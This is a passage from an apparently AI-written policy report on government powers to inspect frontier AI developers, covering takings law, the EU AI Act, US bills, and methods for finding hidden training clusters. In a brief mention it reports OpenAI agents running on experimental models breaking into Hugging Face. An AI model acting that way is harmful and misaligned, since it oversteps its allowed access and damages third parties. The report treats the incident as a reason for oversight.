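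AI labs would worry most about inspectors learning how they train their models. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on pesticides in order to get permission to sell them. The agency could use the research to assess rivals' products and could publish some of it. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed each set of data over:

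- Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed their confidentiality. If the EPA disclosed that data, or used it for a rival's application in ways the law had ruled out, it would be taking Monsanto's property.
- Before and after those years there was no such guarantee. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the data would stay secret, so it had no claim.

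The usual remedy is money, so a company generally can't use this argument to keep inspectors out. It also has to show that it lost something, and it loses nothing if an inspector reads a training recipe and tells nobody. If the regulator publishes the recipe or passes it to a competitor, the company loses its secret and the compensation could be very large.

The government might try to avoid paying by announcing in advance that it will disclose whatever it collects. That worked for the later Monsanto data because the company had chosen to submit it in return for a licence, but it might not work for AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Court said that selling produce was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for the growers' property. A lab would argue that training a model is not such a benefit either. In 2002 a federal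 appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients, because the state could publish the lists without paying.

A company might also argue that the visit itself is a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. But the majority said that ordinary health and safety inspections were generally not takings, since the government may require access as a condition of a permit.

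Preventing inspectors from leaking trade secrets is cheaper than compensating companies afterwards. US federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. Under the US chemical weapons statute, an official who wilfully discloses protected information can be imprisoned for up to five years. OPCW inspectors generally have legal immunity, so the same statute lets a company claim compensation from the US government if one of them takes its secrets. An AI law could adopt these penalties and compensation rules, and could also bar inspectors from working for a competing lab for a year or two. Showing inspectors only what they need would be safer still.

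### Business premises in Europe

In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for the home in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights can cover a company's offices. In November 1985, French competition officials investigating road builders for rigging bids had raided 56 companies at the same time and taken thousands of documents. The law didn't require them to get a judge's approval, and they decided the number, length and scope of the raids themselves. The Court found that France had violated Article 8.

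The judges accepted that governments might have more freedom to enter a company's offices than a person's house, and they haven't insisted on a warrant in every case. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), a case about a competition inspection at a bakery company, the problem was that no judge had authorised the inspection beforehand and none could properly review it afterwards. Thorough review afterwards might have made up for the lack of a warrant.

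The European Union relies on this for its own competition raids. The European Commission can order a company to admit its inspectors, who may examine and copy records and seal rooms overnight. EU law doesn't require a judge's approval, although some countries do before police can help inspectors overcome resistance. A company that obstructs the inspectors faces a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. The energy company E.ON had to pay €38 million over a broken seal.

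In *Deutsche Bahn v. Commission* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission didn't need a warrant because companies could challenge a raid in court afterwards. But it cancelled two later decisions to inspect the German railway company, because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint before the first raid and they then found documents about it. Inspectors at an AI lab could face the same problem if they came to check its security but had been briefed to look for something else.

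British competition officials can enter business premises without a warrant, normally on two working days' notice, though they don't have to give notice to a company they reasonably suspect. They need a warrant to search for documents themselves.

Tax audits are a closer model for routine AI inspections than competition raids, because tax officials can act without suspicion, while the Commission and the British authorities must have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), tax officials auditing one company demanded a copy of an entire server that it shared with two others. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by five votes to two. Officials had sealed the copy while the companies appealed, the companies could be present when it was opened, and officials had to return or destroy what they didn't need. A cloud data centre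 may hold files from thousands of customers, so copying a whole machine during an AI inspection would require safeguards at least as strong.

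## Which powers to inspect frontier AI developers exist, and which are proposed?

The European Union can already demand documents, model access and source code from AI developers. The United States has no federal inspection law written for AI, so officials there rely on companies' cooperation and on older laws about military supply and exports. Three bills in Congress would change that.

### The European Union's AI Act

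The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission supervises the companies through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

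An investigation could go through four stages:

1. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which it discusses its concerns with the company.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documents cover the model's design, the computing power used to train it and, for systemic-risk models, the safety tests. The demand must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
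3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

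None of these stages needs a judge's approval. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A company that ignores a demand for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $900 million.

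Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" covers them, but for most tests it would only need to run the model on the company's machines.

Neither article lets officials enter a building. Another part of the Act gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety inspector over an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a company builds on its own model. Under EU product law, those powers can include entering business premises, but they exist to check the product and probably would not justify a visit to a training cluster.

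A bigger gap is that the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on experimental models, so the Commission might have struggled to demand access to those models. Most large developers have signed a code of practice under which they assess risks during development, but signing is voluntary.

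The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. No fines are known, but a fine within the first four months would have been unusually quick. Early requests for documents would probably be confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell how willing the Commission is to use these powers.

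Britain has no equivalent. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only by agreement with the companies.

### American laws written for other purposes

In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, surveyed the existing American powers that might apply to frontier AI. Two of the most important came from the Defense Production Act and export-control law.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry to meet national defence needs. One section allows officials to demand reports, question witnesses under oath and inspect a company's records, premises and property. They must first define the investigation's purpose and establish that no federal agency already has adequate data. A company that wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the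 threat of a court order would matter more.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in October 2023 to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

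A new president could invoke the Defense Production Act again, as Biden's order did. Critics of that order doubted that a law about military supply could support permanent oversight of commercial software, and no court settled the question. A one-off demand about a model that the armed forces use would be easier to defend. The inspection power, like most of the Act, expires unless Congress renews it. If a lab refused entry, officials would probably need an administrative warrant of the kind *Barlow's* requires.

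Export-control law covers less but gives the government stronger powers. Exporters must keep records for five years and show them to the Commerce Department on request. The department can also issue subpoenas, and its agents can carry out search warrants and make arrests. They could ask a lab where it sent its chips. They could also ask which foreign employees had access to controlled technology, because sharing such technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export.

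These powers apply to a model only if export rules cover it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped them in May. When the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026, records of who could use that model became more relevant to export agents. The law still gives these agents no general power to ask whether a model is safe.

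The 2024 survey is therefore still a fair guide to the statutes, but the Biden-era reporting scheme no longer exists. The Trump administration has instead built up oversight mainly through agreements.

### Voluntary reviews and the Super Intelligence Force

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a testing institute in the Commerce Department try major models before release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

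The Trump administration at first showed little interest in AI safety rules. Its stance changed markedly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Around the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

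A second order followed on 29 September, together with an accord between the government and AI companies. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice-president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is due to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

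*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An executive order can't create fines for private companies without a statute. The deadline therefore probably depends on the accord and on the companies' wish, which may be strong, to stay on good terms with a government that buys their models and controls their exports. The paper describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

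Having an intelligence chief lead this work has practical advantages. Clayton's office sees secret reports about foreign attempts to steal models, and the agencies it coordinates have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which a consumer regulator would take years to acquire.

But if a lab refused to cooperate, the force would have to turn to the Commerce Department, the FBI or a court. The force's findings could also remain classified, so the public and most of Congress could not judge whether the audits were any good.

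The work's safety and intelligence purposes could also become mixed. Safety officials could use a test of how well a model breaks into computers to judge how dangerous it is, while the NSA could use the same results to judge how useful it might be. A company might hold back results if it thought a spy agency would exploit them, and its foreign customers might trust it less. Information it does share could also reach prosecutors, because Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to report certain suspected crimes to the Attorney General.

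A published rule could limit these problems by letting CAISI or the auditors hold the test results and pass intelligence agencies only what those agencies need to counter foreign threats. No such rule is publicly known.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a model needs approval.

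The FRONTIER Act has changed since the summer. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text by Representative Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and sorts their developers by size:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework.
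- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. An independent verification organisation, which is a private body with a Commerce Department licence, must also judge whether its precautions are good enough.

Checking that a company keeps its promises is much easier than deciding whether the promises are adequate. The test of adequacy in the July text is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A verifier would need to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and there is no agreed method for estimating either.

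The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. If a model they approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, they lose their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

Under the size limits, a start-up that had spent $3 billion on training but hadn't sold anything would not count even as a "large" developer, because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions. The regulator couldn't close this gap, since the July text lets it raise the limits but not lower them.

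Penalties under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A company with $30 billion in revenue would have to continue a single violation for 900 days to match the maximum EU fine. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency (FAI, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*), which would probably worry a company more than the fines.

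The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on private verification organisations. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had supported placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and legally requiring all of them to accept such monitors.

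The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

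Testing before internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer sees it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. An evaluator on site could also read logs as the company's staff create them, rather than rely on a later summary. But evaluators who share an office with a company's engineers for years may come to adopt the company's views. Bank supervisors have the same problem, and rotating evaluators between companies would help.

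Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. The sponsors promise due process and civil penalties in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027.

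The table compares these powers. For the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft, the last three columns give the ordinary federal rules, which either bill could change.

| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer | What they may see | Role of the courts | Protection for secrets | Could findings reach the police? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | AI Office staff or appointed experts, with no right of entry | Documents, the model and source code | Review afterwards | Confidentiality rules that cover source code | Possibly, since the rules leave room for criminal cases |
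| Defense Production Act | Federal officials, who may visit | Records, premises and property relevant to the Act | Enforce subpoenas, and probably issue a warrant if the company refuses entry | Officials who wrongly disclose confidential data can go to prison | Uncertain, because the Act restricts disclosure |
| Export-control law | Commerce Department agents | Export records and controlled items | Enforce subpoenas, and normally issue a warrant for an office search | Much of the data is confidential unless release serves the national interest | Yes, the agents investigate crimes themselves |
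| White House measures of 2026 | Government testers and private auditors, by agreement | Whatever the company agrees to show | None in advance | Agreements, and criminal penalties for officials who leak | Yes, intelligence agencies must report certain crimes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Safety framework, governance and risk controls | Hear cases over penalties | Secure submission of reports, and redactions that the company must justify | Reports and referrals can go to attorneys general |
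| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Models awaiting approval | Review afterwards | Trade-secret law | The regulator can refer suspected crimes |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models before internal use or release | Review afterwards | Criminal penalties for officials who leak | Officials can refer suspected crimes |
| California and New York laws | Nobody enters | Published frameworks and incident reports | Hear cases over penalties | Companies may redact trade secrets | Yes, through incident reports or the attorney general |

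In the American cases, officials who want to enter a lab without its consent must also meet the Fourth Amendment's test for inspections.

The rules in the last column also affect how much a company tells its examiners. Engineers may write less down if they expect a safety auditor to pass every note to prosecutors. To avoid this problem in aviation, the United States has NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, receive pilots' confidential safety reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish the pilot. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could do the same, so that an honest report of a failed test stays with the safety regulator while evidence of theft or fraud goes to the police.

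### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, rely on disclosure. Their main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

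California gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case they can report it to the police. New York will give them 72 hours. Neither law creates a right to enter a lab or test a model, but the states' attorneys general can use their general powers to investigate, as California's did by subpoenaing OpenAI.

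California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 18 minutes. New York's limit is $3 million for repeated violations. These laws probably work best by getting companies to make public promises that employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare with what the companies do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, but there is less agreement on who should check them.

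### The case against stronger powers

Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Its supporters fear that approvals would delay useful products and help Chinese competitors. That risk is real for a licensing system, in which every model needs official approval before release, but much smaller for a power to examine models without delaying their release.

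A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses this to argue for private verifiers, on the grounds that they could develop new tests faster than the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says government testing might be faster and more independent, because there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that a federal approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

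Private verifiers have a weaker claim to independence than government evaluators, because a handful of developers would provide nearly all their work. Losing one client could shut an auditor out of a fifth of the market. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules help, but auditors would still depend on the same few clients. Government evaluators avoid this problem, provided Congress pays enough to recruit people who could earn far more at the labs.

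Inspection also creates security risks. Every evaluator with access to a model is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, and a thief could use a central collection of test results to identify which model was worth stealing. These risks are a good reason to keep weights at the lab and limit what evaluators can copy, but a weaker reason to have no inspections, since the lab's own employees could also be recruited and are far more numerous.

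Some developers would accept regulation but want less of it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they are today.

The main argument for compulsory powers is that a company can withdraw its cooperation when an examiner finds something embarrassing. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI (2026)). Even California's subpoena didn't get the state what it wanted from OpenAI, and a voluntary auditor couldn't ask a court to enforce its requests.

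## Could the authorities find an AI project that is being hidden?

The powers described so far depend on officials knowing which company to question or which building to enter. A developer training a forbidden model would try to keep both secret. No country is known to search systematically for hidden AI projects, but researchers who think a single project could endanger everyone have drawn up detailed plans for such a search.

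### Why anyone would want to look

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass, and prison wouldn't deter the few people willing to destroy a city at any cost to themselves, who would number about 8,000 worldwide if they were one in a million.

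Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states get much better at cooperating and at stopping individuals before they act. He calls the latter preventive policing. In its most extreme form, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived, and officers would step in if something looked suspicious. Bostrom calculated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

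Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A critical forum post, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether technology must keep advancing. The point about motives is weaker for AI, because many people who fear superintelligence expect developers who mean no harm to cause an accident.

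AI is also easier to monitor than the imaginary bomb, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, whereas the glass for the bomb is everywhere. As long as that remains true, officials can monitor the chips without monitoring most people.

### What the draft treaty would watch

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the fullest plan of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that thinks superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will doesn't exist yet.

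The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the draft's limit. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring.

To enforce these limits, the draft would require anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 H100s to keep them in a facility declared to an international body. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that sold for about $30,000. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, then monitor their use through cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work.

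The draft restricts research that would make powerful models much cheaper to train, because it could make the limits on computing useless. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. They could also monitor these researchers' employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. Anyone who reported a violation would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum.

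If credible information pointed to a secret site, the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would therefore keep relying on their own intelligence agencies.

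### Ways to find a hidden cluster

Two studies examine the detection methods in more depth: *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Both assume that a well-funded government is hiding the project. Most of the methods should work better against a company, because a company can't order the police to protect its secret.

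Scher and Thiergart would start with the chips, because fewer than 20 factories can make them. Investigators can compare the makers' sales records with the chips that buyers can show them. A gap suggests a hidden cluster but not its location, and if the Indonesian account of the Megaspeed raid is right, investigators who trace the chips may find only an empty rack. Buyers can also evade the check through front companies and smugglers. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably already reached China illegally, and the width of that range shows how little anyone knows about the black market. Baker and colleagues consider random checks on chips, from manufacture to destruction, one of the stronger methods. The difficulty is that officials would have to trace the owners and locations of the millions of chips already sold.

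Electricity use can expose a very large cluster. A site with 100,000 chips needs its own heavy transmission lines, but one with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so someone could easily hide a 6-megawatt cluster inside one. They could also hide it in a factory that already uses a lot of power, which is why the draft treaty's commentary suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. The amount of work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so equally powerful clusters will use less electricity and be harder to detect.

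Governments already have satellites that can photograph substations and cooling equipment and detect waste heat in infrared. Baker and colleagues class these images as a supplement because a determined government could evade them by building underground, underwater or inside another kind of building. But few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and each company involved adds people who might reveal the project.

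Officials could already ask suppliers of cooling systems, transformers and network equipment for their records, which may reveal a site the chip records missed. But ordinary data centres use the same equipment, and a buyer can split orders or lie about their purpose. Baker and colleagues treat supplier records, too, as supplementary.

Interviews can reveal inconsistencies for investigators to follow up, such as three engineers describing the same month's work differently. Investigators can already use this method, but its success depends on how well people lie, and a project can prepare its staff or keep most of them ignorant of its purpose. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

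Whistleblowers can report almost any kind of violation, and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government hiding a project would therefore use a small, carefully chosen team, and AI makes that easier as it takes over more of the engineering.

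A government could also monitor its staff's phones and computers. To get around this, Baker and colleagues propose sending relevant employees, on a regular schedule, to a building that the foreign verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so its length wouldn't identify a whistleblower.

Inspections show whether a suspect building contains chips, and Scher and Thiergart say inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. But they are a poor way to search a whole country, because inspectors need some reason to choose a building. The owner may also move the chips before inspectors arrive or hide them behind a false wall. Inspectors could guard against hidden rooms by checking a data centre's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear sites.

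How easily the authorities could find a hidden project depends heavily on its size. The table gives Scher and colleagues' ratings for one country checking on another, and the time a cluster would take to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 calculations.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Satellite images | Power use | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
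| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not rated useful | Not rated useful | Somewhat useful |

The drafters rate chip sales records and whistleblowers as very useful at all five cluster sizes. That seems generous for a cluster of 16 chips, which one person could buy and run. The ratings are also the drafters' judgement, since nobody has tried to find a deliberately hidden AI cluster in a controlled test.

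More precise methods exist in theory, such as security features inside chips that record what they compute, or devices that monitor the data passing between chips. These mainly check the activity of chips the authorities already know about, and most need years of development. To find a hidden project soon, the authorities would realistically have to rely on records, images and people.

### From a flagged site to a warrant

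Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that use a lot of electricity, and two of them hide a forbidden cluster. An indicator, such as unusual heat, flags 90% of sites with a hidden cluster but also 5% of sites without one. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two sites with a cluster and 49.9 of the 998 without one. A flagged site therefore has about a 3.5% chance of hiding a cluster (1.8 divided by 51.7).

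That is much lower than most people would guess for a test that catches 90% of offenders. Innocent sites are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds.

Suppose officials check the flagged sites with a second indicator that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It clears 95% of the remaining innocent sites, so the chance that a site flagged by both is guilty rises to about 39%. A third such indicator raises the chance to 92%. The last column of the table shows the results if the mistakes overlap, so that each further check wrongly flags half the innocent sites still flagged after the previous one.

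| Indicators that flag the site | Guilty sites left | Innocent sites left | Chance of guilt, independent mistakes | Chance of guilt, overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.62 | 2.5 | 39% | 6% |
| Three | 1.46 | 0.12 | 92% | 10% |

In practice, indicators of a hidden AI project will often overlap. A bitcoin mine uses a lot of power, gives off a lot of heat and has a large substation, so it would look suspicious on all three measures for the same innocent reason. If a site's heat reading is suspicious, a gap in chip sales records would add more evidence than another measure of energy would. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as largely independent, but a small and loyal team could defeat all three.

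Requiring all three indicators also lets more offenders escape. Each hidden cluster has a 27% chance of evading at least one indicator, so officials have a 47% chance of missing at least one of the two clusters.

American courts have never set a percentage for probable cause, but it can be less than an even chance. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of one of them. This suggests that a chance of about one in three can be enough, although the justices also thought the men might have been acting together.

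A judge should therefore refuse a warrant at 3.5% and would almost certainly grant one at 92%. At 39%, many judges would probably grant one, especially if one of the indicators was a detailed tip from an employee. Officials would still have to name a crime, and secret training alone isn't one. Administrative inspections could be based on much weaker evidence, but only if Congress had authorised them.

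Nobody could give the judge these percentages, because the error rates are invented and the number of hidden clusters is unknown. If there were one hidden cluster instead of two, a site flagged once would have a 1.8% chance of containing it. Officials could at least measure how often an indicator is wrong by testing it on sites whose contents they already know. The US Supreme Court accepted similar testing for drug-sniffing dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), holding that a dog's good results in controlled tests can make its alert enough to justify a search.

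Whether officials need a warrant also depends on how they gather the evidence. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents who suspected a man of growing cannabis indoors used informants' tips, electricity bills and an infrared scan of the house to get a warrant. The Court held that the scan was itself a search because it revealed activity inside a home. But in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Court had allowed inspectors to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, while suggesting that satellite technology might be different. An infrared image of a data centre falls between the two cases. The government would have the better argument, since a data centre isn't a home and anyone can now buy satellite images.

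When officials are unsure about a site, Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask the owner for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access or a temporary shutdown. In the example, a few phone calls and utility records might clear most of the 50 innocent sites. Inspecting every flagged site would take more than two and a half years at the draft treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year. However, asking first warns an owner who is hiding a project.

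### Smaller, scattered or stolen

A developer could avoid attention by dividing the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more than using one site, a government could afford it. Each centre would look ordinary from above. The data passing between the centres might reveal the project, but the developer could encrypt it and send it over private cables. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over looking for buildings.

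Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 10,000 chips to train would take about 1,100 two years later and about 40 after five years, too few for satellites or power records to help. Eventually the chips needed would be nearly as common as the glass in Bostrom's example. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research, but research is far harder to police than hardware, since a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new training method. Baker and colleagues don't expect any system to hold back a given ability indefinitely, and see monitoring as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

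A thief who steals model weights needs no training run. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model fits in the memory of 13 H100s. Those chips would fall under the draft treaty's limit of 16 and draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly what an electric shower uses. Investigators could not detect them with any of the methods for finding buildings. They would have to rely on an informant, the thief's communications or harm that the model had already caused. Scher and Thiergart conclude that the best chance to control the use of a dangerous model is to keep its weights in a few well-guarded data centres from the start.

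### Watching the innocent

Almost everyone under this kind of surveillance would be innocent. In the example, a single indicator flags about 28 innocent sites for every guilty one. Bostrom predicted, without endorsing the idea, that after easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He conceded that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual.

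Supporters of monitoring reply that monitoring AI doesn't require anything like Bostrom's tags. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, so the draft treaty's chip rules would hardly affect ordinary people. Scher and colleagues defend the restrictions on research partly on privacy grounds. They argue that if algorithms kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to either monitor those too or give up.

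They answer the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow powers, openness and control by several countries.

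This reply is persuasive about chips. A register of large clusters reveals little about people's private lives, and it resembles the records that governments already keep of dangerous materials. The reply is much weaker about researchers. The draft would ban teaching or publishing certain ideas, and in the United States that ban would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials would check where thousands of innocent people worked and ask what they were working on. The claim that the alternative is worse also depends on superintelligence being close and on the agreement stopping it. A government that doubted either could still use the list of researchers for other purposes.

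## How does a judge decide whether access to an AI project is proportionate?

Officials who find a suspicious data centre must choose how to investigate it, and some methods intrude far more than others. Judges in Germany and Britain ask whether the chosen method is proportionate. American judges ask whether a search is reasonable, a test that leaves out some questions that matter to an AI lab.

### The four parts of the test

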